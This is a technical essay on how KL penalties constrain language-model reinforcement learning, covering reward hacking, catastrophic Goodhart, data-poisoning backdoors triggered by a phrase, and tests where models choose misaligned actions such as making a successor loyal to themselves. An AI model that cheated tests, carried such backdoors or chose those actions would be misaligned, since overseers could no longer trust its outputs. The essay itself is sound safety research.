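Some developers keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a newer version of the policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements but not in total, so the policy can keep improving after it has moved as far as the original penalty allows. Researchers have also proposed replacing the reference model as a remedy for reward hacking.

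The formula for the penalised optimum shows how quickly the limit weakens. Suppose each round trains the policy to its optimum and then makes it the next reference model. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( k·r(x,y)/β )

where π_0 is the original reference model. This is the policy that a single round would have produced with a coefficient of β/k.

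In the earlier example of three answers, four rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, which turns the rarest answer into the usual one. A developer who looked only at the KL for each round would see four small changes of 0.12, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.15 nats, but the final policy is 3.67 nats from the original model, more than four times their sum.

### What keeps a policy near its starting point

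Even without a KL penalty, a policy starts as a copy of an earlier model and learns from its own outputs, and both tend to limit how far it moves from that model.

To see why, let p be the probability that the starting model π_0 gives a correct answer, and let π_c be the starting model restricted to its correct answers. For any policy π that always answers correctly,

KL(π ‖ π_0) = ln(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π_c)

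The first term is the same for every such policy, so π_c is the closest one. An idealised form of reinforcement learning converges to π_c. If each update multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor and then rescales, the probability of wrong answers shrinks to zero and the correct answers keep their original relative probabilities.

Real training only approximates this. Suppose the starting model uses three valid strategies 36, 18 and 6 per cent of the time, as in the diversity example. Keeping only these strategies, in their original proportions, gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the starting model. Cheng and colleagues found that unpenalised training in their simplified model ended with only the most common strategy, which here would give a divergence of 1.02 nats. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that always used the rarest strategy would give 2.81 nats. Reinforcement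 learning favours strategies the model already uses, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever is in the examples.

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, investigates the same effect in trained models. Lambert summarises its main finding as a bias in reinforcement learning towards solutions close to the original policy. The divergence between the original and trained models on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the trained model forgot of its earlier abilities (R² = 0.96). Learning from the model's own outputs fully explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Penalising bad answers, which supervised fine-tuning cannot do, made no noticeable difference.

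Lambert describes another study in which researchers trained models to navigate streets from images and then changed the form of the directions, for example from "north" to "left". Accuracy after the change rose from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. He also shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million answers with β set to zero. The model's divergence from the reference model rose at first, then fluctuated without growing steadily.

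These results are good evidence that a model can learn a new skill without a penalty and keep most of its old ones. They are weaker evidence about safety, because staying close to the starting model can favour misconduct. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes the test by cheating once in 100. Restricting the model to attempts that pass produces a policy that cheats 99 per cent of the time. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to the starting model, so a KL penalty would favour it too.

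Clipping gives less protection over a whole run because its limit resets each update round. *GLM-5* stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times its value at the start of the round. At that rate, a token could become a million times more likely in 56 rounds. The report also describes its reasoning stage as entirely on-policy. If each batch is used for only one update, the ratio of new to old probability is still exactly 1 when the trainer calculates that update, so clipping has no effect.

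### Collapse in long agent runs

Some runs without a KL penalty collapse. Lambert reports that his team tested a small penalty while training TMax, an agent that works through a computer's command line. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. The instability did not appear when the agent took fewer than five turns in a task, and it grew worse beyond ten.

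The length of these runs suggests a numerical cause. Developers usually generate answers with fast software and calculate updates with different software, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the log probabilities differ by only 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 10,000-token run differs by a factor of about 22,000. The policy may also have changed by the time a slow run finishes, so it is trained on text it would now be less likely to write.

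*GLM-5* describes a drop in performance caused by an implementation detail. The model selects a limited number of earlier tokens to read at each step, and some fast implementations of this selection could return different tokens for identical inputs. With those implementations, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps. A slower, deterministic implementation fixed the problem. A KL penalty towards an older model would not have removed the inconsistency, so a collapse at β = 0 does not by itself show that the penalty was needed.

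Developers have responded by comparing the current policy with the policy that wrote the text:

- *GLM-5* ignores any token whose probabilities under the training and generating software differ by more than a factor of two. The report calls this limit β = 2, which readers could easily mistake for a very large KL coefficient.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* ignores poorly scored answers that have become much less likely under the current policy than they were when the model wrote them.
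- A method called DPPO, which Lambert describes, looks at the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. A token that goes from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 has tripled in probability, but the policy has barely changed.

These methods can prevent a training run from breaking down, but they don't limit how far the model can gradually drift from the original. A developer who wants a KL penalty for safety can't rely on them as a substitute.

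Some of the penalty's poor reputation may also come from the way GRPO estimates it. For each sampled token, GRPO usually calculates

ρ − ln ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The average of this quantity is the correct KL divergence, but differentiating it as part of the loss gives the wrong gradient. For newly sampled text, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the order on which the safety argument depends.

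*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. The table shows how strongly each version pushes on a token's log-probability, before multiplying by β, when the two policies are identical.

| Sampled token | Policy's probability | Reference probability | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate |
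|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the policy has almost stopped using | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 999 upwards | 6.9 upwards |
| One the policy has started using | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 downwards | 6.9 downwards |

The usual estimate of the KL penalty pushes a new token down with a strength of at most 1, however unlikely the token is under the reference model, but it occasionally pushes extremely hard to restore tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these large pushes. Developers who found that GRPO worked better without its KL penalty may therefore have been measuring the harm from a poor estimate as well as the harm from staying near the reference model.

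### Rewards that recognise only some correct actions

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest case for keeping the penalty when rewards are checked automatically. The researchers trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to operate websites and phone apps from screenshots. The training data contained about 81,000 steps from recorded tasks, and the reward depended on whether the model's action matched the recorded one. But several actions can be correct at the same step. If a person opened a search page by clicking an icon and the model uses a menu, the model's action counts as a failure even though it would have worked.

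Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability. They accept that dropping the KL penalty often helps in mathematics, but argue that a moderate penalty is critical here. They found that with this penalty, scores on recorded steps better predicted whether an agent would complete real tasks. Developers often use such scores to choose between models because testing each one on live websites is slow and expensive.

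An example shows one way the penalty could have this effect. Suppose a reference model takes the recorded action 40 per cent of the time, an equally good alternative 40 per cent and a wrong action 20 per cent, and only the recorded action earns a reward. The optimal policy under the penalty takes the recorded action more often but keeps the other two in their original ratio of two to one. If it takes the recorded action 70 per cent of the time, it takes the alternative 20 per cent of the time, so it acts correctly 90 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, training could change the ratio, and a policy that takes the recorded action just as often could be correct anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent of the time.

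The penalty also keeps the agent closer to the situations in the recordings. A policy that moves far from its reference model may reach screens that were not in the recorded tasks, and its score on recorded steps is a poor predictor of what it will do there.

The complete training recipe raised success rates on AndroidWorld, a test of tasks on Android phones, by 15.6 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. These gains also reflect better data, changes to supervised fine-tuning and a method that reduces the effect of unreliable failures, so they do not isolate the penalty's contribution. The argument for keeping the penalty is based on the improved link between recorded and live performance, and it is strongest when a check can confirm one good action but cannot recognise other good actions.

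## Whether base models rule out what trusted people would never do

A KL penalty can strongly deter an action only if the reference model gives that action a very low probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a predictor of trusted people will give too much probability to actions those people would never take. They tested part of this argument on a real base model.

### A teacher that says nothing

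Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from Mistral AI, wrote the student's. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier scores how positive it sounds, from 0 to 1, and the policy receives that score as its reward. The policy could plausibly learn to earn this reward by encouraging the student. The conversation ends after 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the reference model, so the KL limit restricts how far the teacher's lines can depart from what Mixtral would have written in the same place.

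Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per nat. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They then built a hard KL budget into the policy. At each token, the network outputs how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software blends the network's probabilities with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount. Three policies had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

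The policies learned to say nothing. When the student also says nothing, the classifier scores the empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but an empty exchange uses very few tokens, so more of them fit in a conversation, and the rewards are added together. If a full exchange took 50 tokens and an empty one took 10, a 250-token conversation could hold five cheerful replies worth at most 5 points in total, or 25 empty replies worth 12.5.

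With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more empty replies. With 10 nats, it could not make that switch or leave every reply empty, but it used almost all of the 10 nats to move towards silence. Most of the divergence came in the first few responses. After several blank lines, Mixtral gave further blank lines a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence. Divergence follows the same pattern for the policy in the proof of Theorem 1.

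Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher's lines were empty about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often than before with 20 nats.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers.

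| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking is clear, at least according to this automated judge. A flawed reward made the teacher worse even with a budget of 10 nats.

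### How rare are silent teachers?

Cohen and colleagues also conclude that Mixtral probably overestimates how often real teachers are silent. A policy that always does something the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats, because e^10 is about 22,000. They find it implausible that in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind, a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data.

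This calculation assumes that the policy is always silent, but the 10-nat policies were not. If a policy was silent in only half of its conversations, the same conclusion would hold only if silent teachers appeared in fewer than about one in 2 billion real conversations. The 20-nat policies were silent more reliably, but for them the threshold is one in e^20, or about one in 485 million.

We can be much less confident that silence is that rare. Web text could include worksheets with blank lines for pupils to fill in, or transcripts that kept the speakers' names but lost their words. Cohen and colleagues present their estimate as a guess and did not count such pages, so the experiment doesn't show that Mixtral gives silence more probability than its training data warrant.

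### Repetition as another explanation

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, describes a feedback loop in which each repetition of a token raises its probability. *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that a model in such a loop has difficulty leaving it. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) cites earlier findings that language models favour repetitive text and that translation models give substantial probability to an empty output.

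A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Mixtral gives the first blank line a probability of 1 per cent, the second 20 per cent, the third 50 per cent, the fourth 90 per cent and each later one 99 per cent. Twenty-five blank lines then use 7.2 nats. If every blank line had a probability of 1 per cent, they would use 115 nats, far more than either budget.

The experiment's settings may have made silence even easier. Mixtral wrote the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the twentieth power before rescaling. A token twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely. Low temperatures are known to cause repetitive text, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts, so a student who had given a few empty replies would probably keep giving them. The KL budget applied only to the teacher's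 lines, not the student's.

Repetition is consistent with the explanation that Cohen and colleagues prefer. After three blank lines, an ideal Bayesian predictor would also expect a fourth, because the transcript is probably one in which the lines are blank. The two explanations differ on whether the prediction is accurate. If a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to a fourth blank line, it is accurate if 90 per cent of real transcripts with three blank lines continue that way, but it has exaggerated the pattern if only 30 per cent do.

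Researchers have not settled whether loops come more often from repetition in the training text or from the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a group of studies supporting each explanation and finds that nobody has compared a broad set of independently trained models on the same measure.

Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify one step of their theory, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. Silence is simple, but not because it is the best way to earn this particular reward. They consider the rest of the argument demonstrated, which seems too strong because the claim that an imitator gives real probability to things its demonstrators would never do still depends on the guess about silent teachers. Theorem 1 also requires an unprecedented event to trigger the change in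 behaviour, and the experiment had none.

### Calibration before reinforcement learning

Studies of calibration give more direct evidence on whether a base model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time.

In the largest recent study, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

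Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a model were right only 60 per cent of the time when its confidence was 70 per cent, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its prediction loss. Training should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict its likely answer. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they could not easily predict their answers, and they became underconfident.

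This supports using a base model as an anchor, but it concerns common answers. A sample of 50 will usually miss any answer with a probability below 1 per cent. Calibration studies also measure errors in percentage points, while the KL penalty depends on ratios. In the earlier example of the deleted files, an error of half a percentage point, which a calibration study could easily miss, removed about three quarters of the penalty.

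### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Post-training usually makes models overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF both worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO.

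*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Its developers had already applied reinforcement learning, so it was not a base model at the start, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found instead that reinforcement learning slightly lowered the calibration error, to 0.135, because the model answered more questions correctly while remaining overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.034. The paper concludes that fine-tuning on examples can restore calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged.

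Reinforcement learning can't fix the problem by rewarding answers with suitable confidence if the model's answers all express about the same confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found almost no variation in confidence among samples from the model before training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the original pretrained model to correct the finished model's overconfidence.

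Base and SFT models are therefore better anchors than models trained by reinforcement learning if the aim is probabilities that match the data. GLM-5's developers distilled it towards checkpoints from its reinforcement learning stages, and those checkpoints' probabilities may well have matched the data less closely.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Cohen and colleagues' argument is about new situations, where there is much less evidence on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues limit their theory to data like the model's training data. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question and less sensitive to wording than the chat version, but a paraphrase is only mildly novel. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models specifically to report suitable confidence and still found calibration difficult on tasks unlike those in training.

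Every base model has to handle unfamiliar input when it writes long outputs. In training it predicts the next token from text by people, but when it writes, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. To measure the effect, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's uncertainty at each position while writing with its average surprise at the next token at each position in human text. The two would be equal for an accurate model.

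In four families of base models, the models' uncertainty rose as they generated text, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at continuing stories and encyclopedia articles. Cao and colleagues calculate that reducing the error tenfold would take about 10 billion times as much data, at the rate they consider typical of ordinary text. The error fell considerably faster for computer code.

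They suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. A model that has seen a word only once is poor at predicting what follows it, so writing that word can make the rest of the text go wrong. In ordinary language, more data always brings more words and ideas that appear only once. This resembles the argument that new situations never run out, but it includes measurements on real models.

The same results complicate the repetition explanation for the silent teacher. Base models produce incoherent text when there is too much uncertainty and loops when there is too little. At a temperature of 1, which Cohen and colleagues used for the teacher's reference probabilities, they usually drift towards incoherence. Mixtral would probably not have fallen silent on its own. The policy had to write the first few blank lines, and the student, at its very low temperature, helped continue the pattern.

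LeBrun and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether an imitator gives too much probability to things its demonstrator would not do. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which every probability is known. They then trained other models on samples of that output and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones.

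The imitators gave too little probability to genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and too much to sentences that LeBrun and colleagues had damaged by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. Training on 30 million sentences instead of 1 million reduced the underestimation of genuine sentences but did not remove it. The underestimation was also worse when the original model's choices were more predictable.

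These were small models, and a garbled sentence is very different from a harmful plan. Still, errors in this direction would make a KL penalty too small for some things the demonstrator would hardly ever write, and too large for unusual things the demonstrator does write.

### Accurate prediction of untrustworthy text

Even a perfect predictor would rule out only what the writers of its data never do. The theory of Cohen and colleagues begins with trusted people, but base models learn from anyone who can put text on the web. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often common in newly trained models, and that developers make them rare only through later training and safeguards. In a LessWrong discussion of the work of Cohen and colleagues, a reader made the related point that normal behaviour isn't necessarily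 safe.

Some writers of web text may be deliberate attackers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

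The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them from the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. However, further training on clean text weakened a similar attack that made a model switch from English to German.

A poisoned base model can be an accurate predictor, because gibberish did follow the trigger in its training data. But a KL penalty toward that model would help preserve the attack. If the model writes gibberish after the trigger 90 per cent of the time, a policy that always does so has a divergence of only 0.1 nats, while a policy that never does has a divergence of 2.3 nats. Souly and colleagues did not test this through reinforcement learning, and gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than sabotage.

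An SFT model learns from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of writers, but it can have the same problem. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

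### Text about AI systems

Web text can teach a model bad conduct without anyone planning an attack. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what a base model learns from discussions of AI, which range from science fiction about evil machines to research on deceptive systems. Their question is relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a predictor may imitate other AIs.

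Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human characters, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent synthetic documents to the ordinary web text. These showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

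They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

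| Text about AI | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Added examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. But even 9 per cent is very high for a safeguard that relies on the base model. If a model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time in a particular scenario, a policy that always chose it would diverge from the model by only 2.4 nats. At 45 per cent, the divergence would be 0.8 nats.

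A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent on these questions, so 45 per cent may partly reflect indifference or poor understanding. The questions also named the bad option, and choosing a named option is far easier than thinking of it. An agent in the middle of an ordinary task might give the same action a much lower probability. The results are good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's choices, but they don't show how often a base model would take such actions unprompted.

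The differences partly persisted after post-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained with extra bad examples started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text but ended up better, perhaps because post-training could target the bad behaviour more easily.

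### What "purely predictive" leaves out

Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller and more selective set of text. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so it remains purely predictive in that sense, but it no longer predicts only what people happened to write.

The models of Tice and colleagues are a well-documented example. They were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens, about half of it long documents and most of the rest a higher-quality mixture. The midtraining included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions and answers, to familiarize the models with the test format. A base model trained on such questions is already partly prepared to answer instructions.

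The synthetic documents are even further from human writing. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million of them with six other language models, including GPT-5 Mini and the reasoning model Olmo3-32B-Think. If a base model learns how AI assistants behave from documents like these, the demonstrator is another AI system, and trusting the base model means trusting whatever shaped that system.

Data added late in training can also have a large effect for its size. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only during midtraining, about the final tenth of training, they still got most of the benefit. Developers can therefore improve an existing base model without starting again. Describing the reference model as "trained on the web" may also leave out the part of its training that most affects how it behaves as an assistant.

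It is unclear how much this applies to commercial models. Cao and colleagues speculate that midtraining explains why newer model families improved more with size in their tests, but of the four families they studied, only Pythia has a public account of its training data, and it is one of the older ones.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether imitators give too much probability to actions their demonstrators would never take, researchers need a demonstrator whose probabilities they know. They could extend the method of LeBrun and colleagues from sentences to actions. The demonstrator could be a language model doing simulated office work, and a program could make certain actions, such as deleting a client's records, as rare as one in a billion. Researchers would train imitators of several sizes on logs of the demonstrator's work, then place them in situations absent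 from those logs.

Measuring the imitators' probabilities would require special methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero when an event's probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from a far smaller one. Dorman and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces the event more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model produces the event half the time, and each such output is 500,000 times as likely as in the original model, the original probability is one in a million.

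Their altered model has the same mathematical form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the rare property in place of the reward. So far, they have demonstrated the method on an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read.

The last stage would be reinforcement learning with a total KL budget and a reward that favours the forbidden action. Because the demonstrator's probabilities are known, researchers could calculate the policy's divergence from both the imitator and the demonstrator, instead of guessing the second as in the Mixtral experiment. The results would separate the competing explanations:

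- If Cohen and colleagues are right, forbidden actions that are simple to describe should stay cheap in new situations even after a hundredfold increase in training data, and complicated ones should cost more.
- If repetition explains the silent teacher, only repetitive actions should be cheap.
- If the most rewarding plan in a varied set of tasks is also cheap, that would support the step that Cohen and colleagues did not verify.

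Researchers could run two smaller tests first. One would repeat the Mixtral experiment with the student at temperature 1, to see whether the teacher still falls silent within the same budget. The other would repeat it with Pythia and search Pythia's training data for transcripts with blank lines, which would replace the guess of one in 22,000 with a count.

Experiments with a simulated demonstrator can test only how accurately a model imitates. To learn whether a particular reference model is safe to stay close to, a developer would have to measure the probabilities it assigns to the actions it is supposed to prevent, including after any trigger phrases the developer can find.

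## Whether a KL limit can contain the reward's errors

An accurate reference model is not enough if the reward greatly overrates some answers the model can write. People who rely on the KL penalty assume that the reward's errors are mild near the reference model and get worse further away. Experiments support the idea that errors grow with distance. Whether they are mild nearby depends on the size and frequency of the largest errors.

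### The founding experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, measured how errors grow with distance. Human judgements are expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences between 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised against these proxies using best-of-N sampling or PPO.

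The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold reward well:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. With best-of-N, the gain in gold reward falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and with reinforcement learning it does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

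Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The fitted curve also suggests that if developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons k times at equal intervals of d, and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward rises by b·d·ln k.

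These results are good evidence that a policy can move too far, but they give less support to the penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, they found that at a given divergence the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so it helped no more than stopping training early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

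A later experiment found a larger benefit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to follow general instructions and stopped every run early. Adding a KL penalty raised the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to reference answers from 21.7 to 27.6 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one. The penalty should have added little if it worked only like early stopping. They had searched for the best penalty coefficient, which gave the penalised runs some advantage.

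### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, e^(sx)·P(r > x) tends to infinity for every positive s, where P(r > x) is the probability that an answer from the reference model scores above x. Stock market returns are a familiar example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

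*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit does not bound the average reward a policy can reach when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, the proof constructs a policy that stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target.

1. Choose a high threshold t. Let p be the reference model's probability of writing an answer that scores above t.

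2. Raise the total probability of these answers to c/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale down all other answers to make room.

3. The boosted answers all score more than t, so they contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average reward.

4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

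The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any probability distribution over finished texts can be produced by some token-by-token policy.

Suppose the reference model's answers get a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. This distribution has a power-law tail and an average reward of 1.5. The table follows the proof with c = 10.

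| Threshold t | Reference probability of scoring above t | Policy's probability | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10^18 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

With c = 1,000 and a threshold of a million, the average reward would be about 1,500, for a KL divergence of 0.03 nats.

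If the extreme scores are mistakes, the policy in the last row is no better than the reference model. It behaves like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000, and the remaining time it produces a text that the reward model vastly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, although the policy could be much worse than the reference model if the rare texts did enormous harm.

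Raising β doesn't solve the problem. The formula for the best penalised policy divides by the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists, and the result of training depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence would probably both keep growing, possibly with some real improvement. With a cap on KL, they expect training to make rare errors more extreme rather than improve quality, because this raises the average reward with less KL.

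An exponential tail is just light enough to prevent this. If answers score above x with probability e^(−x), the same construction with c = 10 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold.

### Errors that are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the penalty's favour. They assume that the proxy reward is the true utility V plus an error X, that V and X are independent and light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, as β falls towards zero, the average true utility of the policy that maximises the penalised reward rises without limit.

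This follows from the formula for that policy, in which the multiplier exp((V+X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Since the error X is independent of the utility V, the second factor doesn't change which utilities the policy favours, and at each β the policy is as good as one trained on V alone. But the error still adds to the KL divergence without raising utility. If V and X are normal with equal variance, half of the rise in the proxy reward is a rise in utility, and the gain in utility at a given KL divergence is 71 per cent of what a perfect reward would have achieved.

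The gold reward fell in OpenAI's experiment, which this kind of error cannot explain. Gao and colleagues suspected that the proxies had learned patterns that fail outside their training data, such as that longer answers are better. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that the answers with the largest errors also tend to have low utility.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher rewards then mostly finds mediocre answers with large positive noise. Their average utility approaches 1, not the 0 that the paper states, because the better answers in the noisy range need less noise to reach a high reward. With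 an exact reward, average utility would rise without limit. So although light tails rule out unlimited reward at vanishing KL, they don't guarantee that optimisation will do much good.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a reference model's output.

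A sample of 16,000 texts would miss a one-in-a-billion error, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to attack chatbots. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary Llama answers would produce the same KL divergence and should gain far more.

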